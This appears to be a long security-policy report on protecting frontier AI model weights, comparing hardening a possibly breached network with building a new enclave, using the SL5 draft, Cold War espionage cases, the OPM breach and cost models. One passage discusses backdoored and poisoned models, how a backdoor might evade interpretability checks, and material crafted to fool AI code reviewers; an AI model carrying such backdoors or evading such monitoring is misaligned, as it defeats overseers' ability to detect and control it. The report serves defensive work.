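Under the SL5 draft, the lab receives outside data in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Automated tools examine everything a model might read, including text, code, images, audio and settings files. Data that passes can move inside. The tools quarantine anything suspicious, and people review all of it or a sample. Thiergart and colleagues also want the lab to record which version of the tools checked each file, so that it can rescan old data when the tools improve.

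The draft describes the best available detection as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and lists as an open problem whether reliable detection is possible at all. It also warns that attackers may write material to fool the AI systems that review code, and may poison the software and the training data together.

Screening is still worth doing because it stops careless attacks and makes the others harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to test whether the filter still catches them, which would reveal tampering with the filter. They also recommend recording each piece of data's origin and every change to it, keeping the data in storage that nobody can alter, and requiring two people to approve changes. If the lab later discovers a poisoned source, it can use these records to work out which models used that source.

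The lab should apply the same procedure to files from its own old network, even if the draft doesn't count them as "external". It can also bring in fewer files, leaving behind datasets with no known origin and libraries that only one abandoned experiment used. For data it does need, a copy direct from the original supplier is better than one stored on a server an intruder may have controlled.

After training, the lab can test the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne think that prompting it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. Examining the model's internal activity works better in some experiments, but an attacker who knows the method can try to design a backdoor that evades it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend treating the finished model as untrustworthy by limiting its powers and monitoring it constantly. An enclave that already confines its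 models to narrow tasks would have done part of this.

### The drives that carry the files

Files usually reach an air-gapped network on a physical drive. In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, known as agent.btz, spread to both unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon banned USB drives for a time and took about fourteen months to clean up its networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later attributed the drive to a foreign intelligence agency.

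In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed the 17 publicly known sets of malware for attacking air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no known case of attackers using the sounds or radio signals that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. The review could include only attacks that someone had detected, and attacks that use sound or radio might be harder to detect. Even so, a lab with limited time should probably secure its USB drives before it defends against these signals.

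Most of these attacks targeted Windows, and many relied on features that open files automatically when someone connects a drive. The lab can turn those features off, use only new, registered drives, and copy files through a simple machine that accepts a short list of formats. It can also bring files in over a data diode, a link whose hardware allows traffic in only one direction, or on write-once discs that never leave. Either method makes it much harder for malware to send anything back. The encrypted disks that the SL5 draft requires for large transfers between Weight Enclaves need the same care, because encryption protects the contents if someone steals a disk but doesn't protect against malware that the sending machine wrote to it.

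## Whether new hardware and newly vetted staff can be trusted

Even if a lab checks every file that enters an enclave, someone may have altered its servers at the factory, or one of its administrators may work for a foreign state. Advocates of a clean start expect new machines and fresh vetting of staff to reduce both risks. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from the Second World War and the Cold War, when American officials tried a clean start with equipment, with a building and with people. Enough is now known to show how each attempt went.

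### New equipment for the Moscow embassy

In 1983, a friendly government told the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The National Security Agency (NSA) assumed that the US embassy in Moscow was a target too. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), NSA's published history of the case, describes the agency's response, Project GUNMAN. NSA set out to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall and to examine the old equipment back in the United States instead of searching it on site.

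The US embassy in Moscow had no central inventory of its equipment, and its machines often didn't match their diagrams. NSA staff took apart and X-rayed each replacement machine so that they could later tell if anyone had changed it. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy, fastened the wrapping with microscopically marked staples, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when a door opened. Embassy employees thought they were getting an upgrade when about ten tons of equipment was shipped to Moscow in May 1984 and about eleven tons came out. People carried most of it by hand because the Soviets had switched off the lift.

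On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil in the power switch of an IBM typewriter. X-rays showed electronics inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. The bug detected most of the characters typed by sensing the movement of the parts that positioned the type ball, and it transmitted them in short radio bursts. Its operators could turn it off when inspectors visited. NSA found six bugged typewriters among the 44 in the returned shipment, and inspectors then found seven more at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The earliest of these 16 machines had arrived in 1976.

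The embassy case is strong evidence for replacing equipment instead of relying on a search. A technician who examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978 X-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, and so missed the bugs, which ran on batteries at the time. Even in 1984, many of NSA's searchers expected the bug to be in the encryption machines. Removing a bugged typewriter from the building stopped it from leaking information, whether or not anyone understood how the bug worked. A lab that replaces its servers should still keep some of the old ones and take them apart, since they may show what the intruder was doing.

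The replacement was incomplete, though. The embassy needed 250 typewriters and NSA could get only 50, which went to the most sensitive offices. The bugged typewriters had also been new once. Soviet intelligence most likely altered them while customs officials held them on the way to the embassy, and some had arrived as recently as January 1984. The replacements were safer because NSA had guarded them throughout the journey. A lab that orders new servers and has them delivered by ordinary freight is taking much the same risk as the embassy originally did. (NSA later used this weakness itself. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe its staff opening shipments of network equipment to install implants.)

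### The new embassy building

While NSA was replacing the typewriters, the United States was building a new embassy in Moscow. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, a 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union build the structure with its own materials and left only the interiors of the top four floors entirely to the Americans. NZPA-AFP's *New Moscow compound riddled with 'bugs'* reported that much of the building came as prefabricated modules from a Soviet site closed to American inspectors. A diplomat interviewed by ADST, which collects oral histories from the US foreign service, recalled that people generally felt the Americans would protect themselves by building the sensitive rooms, and that nobody had thought the rooms themselves might be compromised.

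According to a speech in the Congressional Record (1990), bugging at the new US embassy building in Moscow was first discovered in 1980 and confirmed in 1982 and 1983, but construction continued until August 1985. The concrete sections were full of sophisticated listening devices, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), and investigators concluded that they could never guarantee the building was clean. President Reagan said in 1988 that it had to be torn down. *Reconstruction of U.S. Embassy, Moscow*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, put the cost of demolition and rebuilding at $270 million or more, and Congress didn't fund the plan for 1991. In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador drawings of the bugs, but the Americans could not be sure the drawings were complete.

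American contractors rebuilt only the top of the US embassy in Moscow, adding four new floors for the ambassador and other senior diplomats. The embassy kept the six lower, "dirty" floors for clerical work. The Seattle Times' *Behind The Veil, New U.S. Embassy Rises In Moscow* (1997) put the cost at $240 million, or $376 million including the money spent before work stopped. The building opened in 2000, almost 21 years after the cornerstone ceremony.

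The Soviets took more care with their new embassy in Washington than the Americans, who had spent years constructing a new building with Soviet devices already in the walls. After the Soviets found bugs at their own site, including one in a toilet partition, they inspected all building material as it arrived, and eight observers had to approve anything that moved on the site, according to *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987). Whether a new facility is clean depends mostly on who makes its parts and who watches them until they are installed.

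### Who makes the parts of an AI data centre

An American lab has far more choice of suppliers than the Moscow embassy had, but it still depends on parts from places where Chinese intelligence may have access. Harris and Harris are most worried about the remote-management controllers inside servers, which run even when the server is off and can read its start-up firmware. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these controllers.

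Harris and Harris expect that China is already targeting ASPEED, but they give no public evidence that it has succeeded. The concentration in one supplier is a problem either way, because a server bought to replace a suspect one will quite likely contain another ASPEED chip. An implant added at the supplier could therefore be in both the old network and the new enclave.

Harris and Harris also say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that back-door electronics have been found in Chinese-made transformers. For the second claim they link to a news report by the broadcaster CBN, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim. Someone who controlled a transformer could cut the power and stop a training run, but couldn't use it to read model weights. The risk of a power cut like this is the same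 in an old data centre as in a new one.

The AI chips mostly come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that Harris and Harris call "likely heavily infiltrated". Their public evidence is mainly a history of technology leaking from TSMC to mainland China, including lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 in which TSMC accused former employees of taking its secrets to a Chinese rival. Secretly altering chips during production is much harder than stealing a design, and there is no public evidence that anyone has altered TSMC's AI chips in this way.

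A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. No AI lab can do that. Harris and Harris expect that moving the critical supply chains to America or its allies would take years. In the meantime, they want an American-made management controller simple enough for outsiders to audit, and rules requiring suppliers to disclose where their controllers come from.

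Thiergart and colleagues assume that labs will keep buying from commercial suppliers. Under the SL5 draft, labs would list every direct supplier, rank them by how much damage a bad part could do, and buy from more than one where possible. Suppliers would have to pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors. Labs would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features the draft requires work.

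Sample testing works well if a whole batch has the same fault, but it is poor at finding a few altered items. If NSA had examined only five of the 44 returned typewriters, chosen at random, it would have had a 46% chance of missing all six bugged ones. If an attacker alters 10 chips in a delivery of 50,000 and the lab tests 500, the chance that the sample includes even one altered chip is about 10%. Even then, the tests could miss the change, because a chip with a hidden trigger could pass every one.

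An enclave still helps if some of its hardware is compromised. The typewriter bugs transmitted by radio, which the shielding in the SL5 draft should block. The limit on outgoing data restricts how much an implant can send over the network, but neither measure prevents sabotage.

### Approved staff at Los Alamos

At least four people who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory the US Army opened in New Mexico in 1943 to design the atomic bomb, spied for the Soviet Union. The laboratory had much of what advocates want from an enclave, including a new, remote site, guards, censored mail and staff whom security officers had approved.

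Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, was already a spy when he arrived in 1944 with a group of British scientists. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when the project hired him. Some months later, while on leave in New York, he approached the Soviets because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. David Greenglass was an army machinist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him after he started work at the site. Historians publicly identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

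A better background check might have kept Fuchs out, since he had belonged to the German Communist Party. Hall and Greenglass hadn't begun working for Soviet intelligence when they arrived, so a check couldn't have found that work. The fence was also ineffective because staff could leave the site, and Fuchs and Greenglass passed information to a courier in Santa Fe and Albuquerque. The laboratory caught none of the four during the war.

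The spies at Los Alamos took information small enough to remember or to write on a few sheets of paper. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Los Alamos is therefore a discouraging precedent for protecting algorithmic secrets, but it is less relevant to weights, which nobody can memorise.

### The five staff levels in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose to give every job at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access at level 1 to the custodians of the weights at level 5. Requirements get stricter with each step:

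| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel, agreement to two-person rules |
| 5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

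Employees at all levels fill in the disclosure form, which is modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern. These repeated checks are the part of the scheme most likely to catch someone like Hall or Greenglass, who changed sides after being hired.

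The draft also assumes that vetting will sometimes fail. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, including at least one level 5 custodian. Only level 5 staff may enter the secured rooms without an escort, and even they can't be there alone. If one custodian in 500 were disloyal, about one in 250,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two disloyal custodians. The real protection is weaker, because a disloyal custodian may be able to choose a careless partner. The government guidance that the draft draws on suggests rotating the pairs.

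The escort rule could be expensive. Researchers on the SL5 Network have to work from a secured room, so the rule, read literally, requires each of them to have either level 5 vetting or a level 5 escort all day. Far more people would then need level 5 vetting than the few who look after the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say it is an open question whether it can ever be enough for SL5. Government investigators can run checks that a company can't. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes checks against federal financial and law enforcement databases, and some agencies also require a polygraph test. Automated systems then keep checking cleared staff for warning signs such as foreign travel, suspicious financial activity and links to terrorism. To get similar help, a lab might need classified contracts, an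 information-sharing arrangement or a new law.

Government vetting also has serious gaps. Several national security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful public information. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was a CIA officer selling secrets to Moscow. Government help would probably improve a lab's vetting, but the lab would still need the two-person rules.

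### Vetting people who already work at the lab

An enclave needs the engineers who wrote the training code and know why it fails, and a lab with six months can't replace them with newly vetted hires. The lab hired many of these engineers when its vetting was less strict. If one of them already works for a foreign intelligence service, that person has a strong reason to volunteer for the enclave.

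Suppose a lab has 500 technical staff and each has a one-in-500 chance of being a recruited insider. If all of them move into the enclave, the chance that it contains at least one insider is about 63%. If only 50 move, it is about 10%. Choosing a small team therefore greatly reduces the risk before any vetting starts, although the lab will tend to pick the people with the most access, whom a foreign service would also most like to recruit.

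Suppose the lab re-vets all 500 with a check that catches half of the insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If there is one insider, the check has a 50% chance of missing them and also flags about 25 loyal people. Some of those 25 may be the only ones who understand an important part of the system.

Security officers on the Manhattan Project objected to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, because he had communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered them to clear him anyway because the work couldn't do without him. Most historians think Oppenheimer never spied, so the officers' suspicion was probably mistaken. An AI lab under time pressure will be tempted to make similar exceptions, and it won't know which are safe.

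It is also unclear what a lab should do with someone who fails vetting. Dismissing them could lead to a lawsuit and would send a resentful expert to a competitor, possibly abroad. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let labs hire and dismiss people on the basis of background checks. A less drastic option is to keep the person out of the enclave but let them keep writing code, which others review and sign before it runs near the weights. The lab keeps most of their expertise and doesn't have to decide whether they are disloyal. This works badly for the few people who administer the enclave's machines, so the lab should vet them first.

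### Talent, discrimination and privacy

Strict vetting could drive away researchers that American labs need. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were foreign-born, and that a fairly high portion of employees were Chinese nationals.

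Rules based on nationality can be very disruptive. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

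Just Security recommends matching the checks to what each person can access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, and the few who can move raw weights would get the strictest one. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach. Matching checks to access answers much of the objection about talent, provided that the group under the strictest review stays small, which the escort rule makes harder.

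Discrimination is a more difficult objection. Harris and Harris say that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, including some US citizens, and pressures them through relatives in China. A lab that distrusted everyone of Chinese origin in response would treat the people at risk of coercion as suspects. It would probably also break US employment law, which generally forbids discrimination by national origin. Screening by national origin would also have done little to stop spying at Los Alamos, where Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all Americans.

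A fairer method is to ask everyone about the same specific ties. US arms-export rules already work this way in some cases. Under them, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access, and screening covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial links. People with family in China would still bear more of the burden because they have more such ties to report. Export law also limits how neutral a lab can be, because some controlled work requires a separate licence for each Chinese national, and the government's policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse those licences.

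Privacy law may prevent some of the checks. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must tell them what it covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Nevo suggests exceptions in employment law, citing the nuclear industry as a precedent. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation on access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies help with vetting, which may make this possible.

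That would protect the government's sources, but an employee could lose access to their work over an allegation they never see and can't correct. With 25 false alarms for every insider, this would happen mostly to loyal people. A lab that uses such recommendations should at least let the employee appeal to someone cleared to read the evidence, and offer them a comparable job outside the enclave in the meantime.

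## Doing both: timing, cost and the order of work

A lab can delete spare copies of its weights this week, but it can't open an enclave until it has machines, secured rooms and vetted staff. This difference in timing is the main argument for doing both. The lab hardens its existing network now while it builds the enclave, and puts only future models in the enclave.

Moving the current models into the enclave wouldn't undo any theft that has already happened. An enclave is most useful for a model whose weights have never been anywhere else. If the lab leaves the current models where they are, it needs to move only the material for the next training run.

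The drawback is that the same security engineers have to do both jobs, and until they finish the enclave, the old network still holds all the weights. How much this matters depends largely on how long the enclave takes to build.

### How long an enclave takes

The published estimates have different end points:

| Source | Goal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | Reaching SL4 | 1.5 to 2 years |
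| Nevo | A national programme to make SL5 possible | 2 to 3 years |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Making SL5 possible at frontier labs | By 2028 or 2029 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Switching to SL5 once it is possible | Up to 6 months |

Harris and Harris published their estimate in April 2025. Twenty months later, the leaked reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The estimate could still be right, because it presumably counts from when a lab commits to the work. If it is right, a lab that committed in December 2026 would reach SL4 between the middle and the end of 2028.

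The six-month figure covers only the last step, at labs that already have the buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to prepare now so that they can decide later, which means paying for shielded halls and special chip features before knowing whether they will use them. That could be fairly cheap if a lab adds them to a data centre it was going to build anyway, but expensive if it needs a separate building that may stand idle.

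The first models that need SL5 could arrive before any facility is ready for them. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, a lab may have to run those first models on a hardened network, so it shouldn't treat hardening as a stopgap that it can do badly.

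Nevo proposes a useful intermediate step in which the US government first builds small pilot sites that can run finished models but can't do the main training, which needs far more chips. These sites would test the technology and serve as "emergency" facilities for models that prove critical only after training. An intruder could still copy such a model during training on the old network, but would lose access to it once the lab moved the weights and deleted the old copies. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale with a few racks of new machines.

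Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, and Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars. Before they are built, Nevo wants a study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be retrofitted to meet the standard. This plan therefore leaves open the choice between retrofitting and new construction, whereas Harris and Harris's sources had tentatively concluded in favour of new construction.

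### Anthropic's six-week delay

A lab can also gain time by postponing the model. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

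Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to other projects, including alignment. This addresses the shortage of engineers more directly than delaying pretraining does, although not everyone who trains models can do security work.

Anthropic's measures include restricted clusters for weights, which may be true enclaves or better-guarded parts of the old network, depending on whether they have their own login system and administrators' computers. Six weeks is too short to put up a building or have new chips made, so most of the improvement in that time has to come from facilities and equipment that Anthropic already had or had on order.

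Even so, it makes sense to do the security work before training, so that the model is protected from its first day. If the work were done halfway through a run, an intruder could already have copied an early version.

Opinions differ on how large a setback the delay would be. Amodei called it "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

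Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race, while Lifland was estimating when AI would reach certain abilities. Research continues during the delay, so the lab should recover much of the lost time. Lifland meant the small number as a criticism, because the AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down far more, but the small number is encouraging for a lab that wants time for security work.

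A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up less by pausing than Amodei implied. Any security work done during the pause would still help protect the weights, so the objection matters more for judging Anthropic's sacrifice than for judging the method.

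### An agency that built a second network

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tried to harden a breached network while building its replacement, and its inspector general followed the attempt closely. OPM manages the federal workforce and, at the time, also ran background checks for security clearances. In March 2014, it learned that someone was copying data out of its network. Investigators later found malware dating from 2012, according to CyberScoop.

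AP's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out* describes how OPM staff watched one intruder for months before removing them in an operation staff called the "Big Bang", but missed a second intruder. The thieves took background-check data on about 21.5 million people and fingerprints from 5.6 million, according to SecurityWeek.

OPM originally planned to improve its existing network and stay in it. While installing the upgrades, officials decided it would be better to start again. In September 2014, they designed a new environment called the Shell, to be housed in two commercial data centres. Applications could move in only after OPM had rebuilt them to work with the Shell's security features.

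OPM's inspector general, Patrick McFarland (2015), in *Flash Audit Alert*, set out the project's four phases:

| Phase | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Add security tools to the old network | OPM declared it complete by June 2015 |
| Shell | Build the new environment | Built, then shut down |
| Migration | Rebuild the applications and move them | Abandoned |
| Cleanup | Retire the old equipment | Abandoned |

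McFarland supported the repairs to the old network and agreed that a new environment was a good long-term goal, but he objected that OPM had started to build without knowing what it would have to move. Its estimate of $93 million covered only the Tactical and Shell phases. A few years earlier, OPM had needed two years and more than $30 million to move a single financial system off its mainframe, in a project McFarland considered relatively well managed.

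*Interim Status Report on OPM's Responses to the Flash Audit Alert* (McFarland, 2015) put the number of applications to move this time at up to 400, large and small. OPM expected to move them in 18 to 24 months. When McFarland's staff asked how OPM would pay, officials said, in essence, that they would find the money somehow. In July 2015, a Senate committee rejected a request for $37 million to speed up the move.

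OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, replied that the full business case McFarland wanted would take eight months to a year to prepare and would delay urgent work. An AI lab with a training deadline would probably say the same. That delay is a good reason to start hardening without a detailed plan, and McFarland accepted it for that phase, but it's a much weaker reason to build a second network that way. OPM's new network was useless until the agency could move something into it.

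McFarland warned that if the money ran out halfway, OPM would have to run both environments indefinitely, which would stretch its staff and could make both less secure. In *Second Interim Status Report*, acting inspector general Norbert Vint (2016) found that OPM was spending about $25 million a year to maintain the new environment. For the next four years, OPM planned to put only 20% to 25% of the project's IT spending into modernising and moving applications. Most of the rest would go on keeping two environments secure and running.

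By then, the government had also decided to move the background-check systems to the Defense Department. OPM's most sensitive records would therefore never enter the Shell, and the project would lose the background-check fees expected to provide much of its funding.

The contractor building the Shell went out of business in May 2016. OPM abandoned the project and shut down both new data centres, according to OPM Office of the Inspector General's *U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Fiscal Year 2017 IT Modernization Expenditure Plan* (2018). But it kept many of the security tools it had bought for the Shell and installed them in the old network.

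The hardening had mixed results too. After declaring the Tactical phase complete, OPM found fundamental security flaws in the website where people filled in background-check forms, and took it offline for several weeks. According to a GAO review cited by FedSmith (2018), OPM had fully carried out only 11 of 19 recommendations from the government's computer emergency team.

The dates may matter most to an AI lab. According to CyberScoop, the intrusions that investigators linked to Chinese groups continued until May 2015, eight months after OPM designed the Shell. All the data was still in the old network during that time, so the new one did not protect it.

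OPM isn't a close match for an AI lab. It depended on old mainframes and had six chief information officers in under three years. Krebs on Security (2016) summarised a congressional report on the breach as a list of blunders that started with the senior leadership. A lab has newer software and far more money. It can also avoid most of the migration, which OPM never managed to fund, by putting only future models in the enclave.

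The lab would still have two networks to run. It would also have to check every file that enters the enclave, vet staff, pay a second group of administrators and accept slower research, all of which are easy to leave out of a construction budget. OPM's experience suggests estimating these before construction starts, and buying tools that work on either network so that the money isn't wasted if the enclave fails.

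### When a new enclave is worth the cost

A simple model can show what the decision depends on. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The model uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an intruder is already in the old network.
- *e* is the chance that hardening neutralises that intruder.
- *c* is the chance that the enclave inherits the intruder's foothold.
- *V* is the loss if someone steals the weights.
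- *D* is the extra cost of building the enclave, including any delay.

The model ignores intruders who arrive later, and assumes that any intruder who keeps a working foothold near the weights will steal them. If the lab only hardens its network, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *e*)*V*. If it also builds an enclave for the weights, its expected loss is *pcV*, plus the building cost *D*. Building therefore pays when:

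*p*(1 − *e* − *c*)*V* > *D*

Suppose that hardening has a 60% chance of success, the enclave has a 20% chance of inheriting the foothold, and building the enclave costs 5% of what the lab would lose in a theft. Then 1 − *e* − *c* is 0.2, and building is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the network is already compromised, is above 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25%. A lab that agrees with Harris and Harris that the labs are "almost certainly" penetrated should therefore build, but one that puts the chance at 10% would need another reason to.

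The threshold is sensitive to the other two chances:

| Hardening succeeds (*e*) | Enclave inherits foothold (*c*) | Building pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | Never |

In the last row, the intruder is as likely to reach the weights in the enclave as in the hardened network, so the lab would pay for the enclave and gain nothing. The lab gains nothing whenever *c* is at least 1 − *e*, which could easily happen if it copies old files carelessly or vets its administrators badly. Halving *c* from 20% to 10% lowers the threshold from 25% to 17%, so careful checks on what enters the enclave can be worth as much as a large cut in building costs.

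The evidence on evictions suggests that *e* is low for an undetected state intruder who has had years to prepare. But *c* could also be high, because a lab has to move so much code, data and staff across.

Hardening the old network before copying anything to the enclave should help, because it should remove some of the footholds that would have reached the enclave. If a foothold's 40% chance of surviving hardening were independent of its 20% chance of reaching the enclave, the chance of both would be 8%, and the threshold would fall from 25% to about 16%. The two probably aren't independent, because an intruder skilled enough to survive hardening is also more likely to have hidden something in the training code. In the worst case, hardening misses every foothold that would reach the enclave, and the threshold stays at 25%.

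#### Weights that stay behind during construction

So far the model assumes that the enclave is ready before the lab creates any of the weights it wants to protect. Let *s* be the share of *V* that comes from models on the old network during construction. The enclave helps only with the rest, so the condition becomes:

*p*(1 − *e* − *c*)(1 − *s*)*V* > *D*

With the original numbers, the threshold rises quickly:

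| Share of value left in the old network (*s*) | Building pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% |

At three-quarters or more, building doesn't pay even if the lab is certain that it has an intruder.

The right value of *s* depends on how AI develops. A lab might plan three generations of models, each worth twice as much as the last, and finish the enclave after the first. Only a seventh of the total value would then stay outside the enclave, and the threshold would rise to just 29%. But if the first model can automate AI research, a thief who gets it may be able to build the other two without stealing them. In that case, almost all the value would be in the first model, which the enclave would be too late to protect.

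For the lab with six months, this favours a modest enclave that is ready on time. Suppose the lab can set up new machines in a closed-off part of an existing hall before training starts, at a cost of 2% of *V* and with a 25% chance of inheriting a foothold. The threshold is then about 13%. A better enclave in a new building might have only a 10% chance of inheriting a foothold, but cost 5% of *V* and be ready only after half the value had already been exposed, which would raise the threshold to 33%.

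#### Who pays, and what the model leaves out

*V* also depends on whose loss it is. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that a company that spends heavily on security alone can fall behind its competitors. Suppose the lab would bear a fifth of the total loss. A building that costs 5% of the total would cost 25% of the lab's own loss, and with the original *e* and *c* the lab would not recover that cost even if *p* were 100%. The country would still benefit at any *p* above 25%, which supports Nevo's case for public money.

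The same arithmetic can show how much a delay is worth. If six more weeks of work raised *e* from 60% to 70%, a lab relying on hardening alone would reduce its expected loss by 0.1*pV*. At *p* = 25%, that is 2.5% of *V*, so the delay would be worthwhile if the lab lost less than that by waiting. If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is roughly right, the loss from waiting could be well below that threshold.

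The model's largest omission is later intrusions. An air-gapped enclave should be harder to break into in the future than a hardened network, which is a reason to build one even when *p* is low. The model therefore probably understates the case for an enclave, especially for a lab that expects to keep valuable weights in it for many years.

### How often to reset a system that looks clean

The break-even model treats prior compromise as a single event, but a state that loses its access will probably try again. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of repeated contest as a game between an attacker and a defender.

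A defender and an attacker compete for control of something valuable, such as a password or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and every move has a cost. Neither can see the other's moves, so the defender learns who is in control only by making a move. For a whole network, the defender's move is to patch every machine, reset all passwords and reinstall critical servers. The attacker's move is a campaign to compromise the network thoroughly. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus the cost of their moves.

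If a defender waits for signs of an intruder, an attacker who avoids detection has as much time as they want. In this game, resetting the system regularly can therefore be worthwhile, even if nobody has detected anything and some resets turn out to be unnecessary.

How often to reset depends on the costs. Suppose the defender resets at regular intervals and the attacker can't tell when. An attacker who breaks in at a random moment keeps control for at most half an interval on average. If that much control is worth less to the attacker than the cost of breaking in, attacking makes no sense. The defender can therefore deter the attacker by resetting more often than once every 2*k* days, where *k* is the cost of a break-in, measured in days of control.

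If a break-in costs the attacker as much as 60 days of control are worth, the defender has to reset slightly more often than every 120 days. Suppose each reset costs the defender the equivalent of 10 days. Van Dijk and colleagues also worked out the equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its pace:

| | Cheap resets | Expensive resets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a reset | 10 days | 60 days |
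| Cost of a break-in | 60 days | 10 days |
| Defender resets every | 120 days | 720 days |
| Attacker breaks in every | 720 days | 120 days |
| Attacker is in control for | 8% of the time | 92% of the time |

The two columns show the same costs reversed. When resets take a lot of resources, the defender can't do many of them, and the attacker has control nearly all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise organisations to reduce the resources each reset takes. One way is to run services on virtual machines, simulated computers that staff can replace from a clean copy much more easily than they can rebuild a physical server.

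Rebuilding a small enclave should cost much less than fully evicting an attacker from the company network, and the lab can do it between training runs. This is another reason to build an enclave, and the break-even model does not include it.

If a lab resets its systems at regular intervals, an attacker who learns when the last reset happened can break in again straight afterwards and keep control for most of the interval. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that the defender can remove this advantage by randomizing the time between resets. A lab should therefore randomize its reset dates and keep them off the company calendar.

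#### Why weight theft needs a data limit as well

FlipIt doesn't fit weight theft exactly. Van Dijk and colleagues say it suits an attacker who wants lasting control, not one with a single task. Even in the better column of the table, the attacker has control for about 60 days out of every 720. That is a poor result for someone who wants to watch a network continuously, but it is more than enough time to copy a 2-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second.

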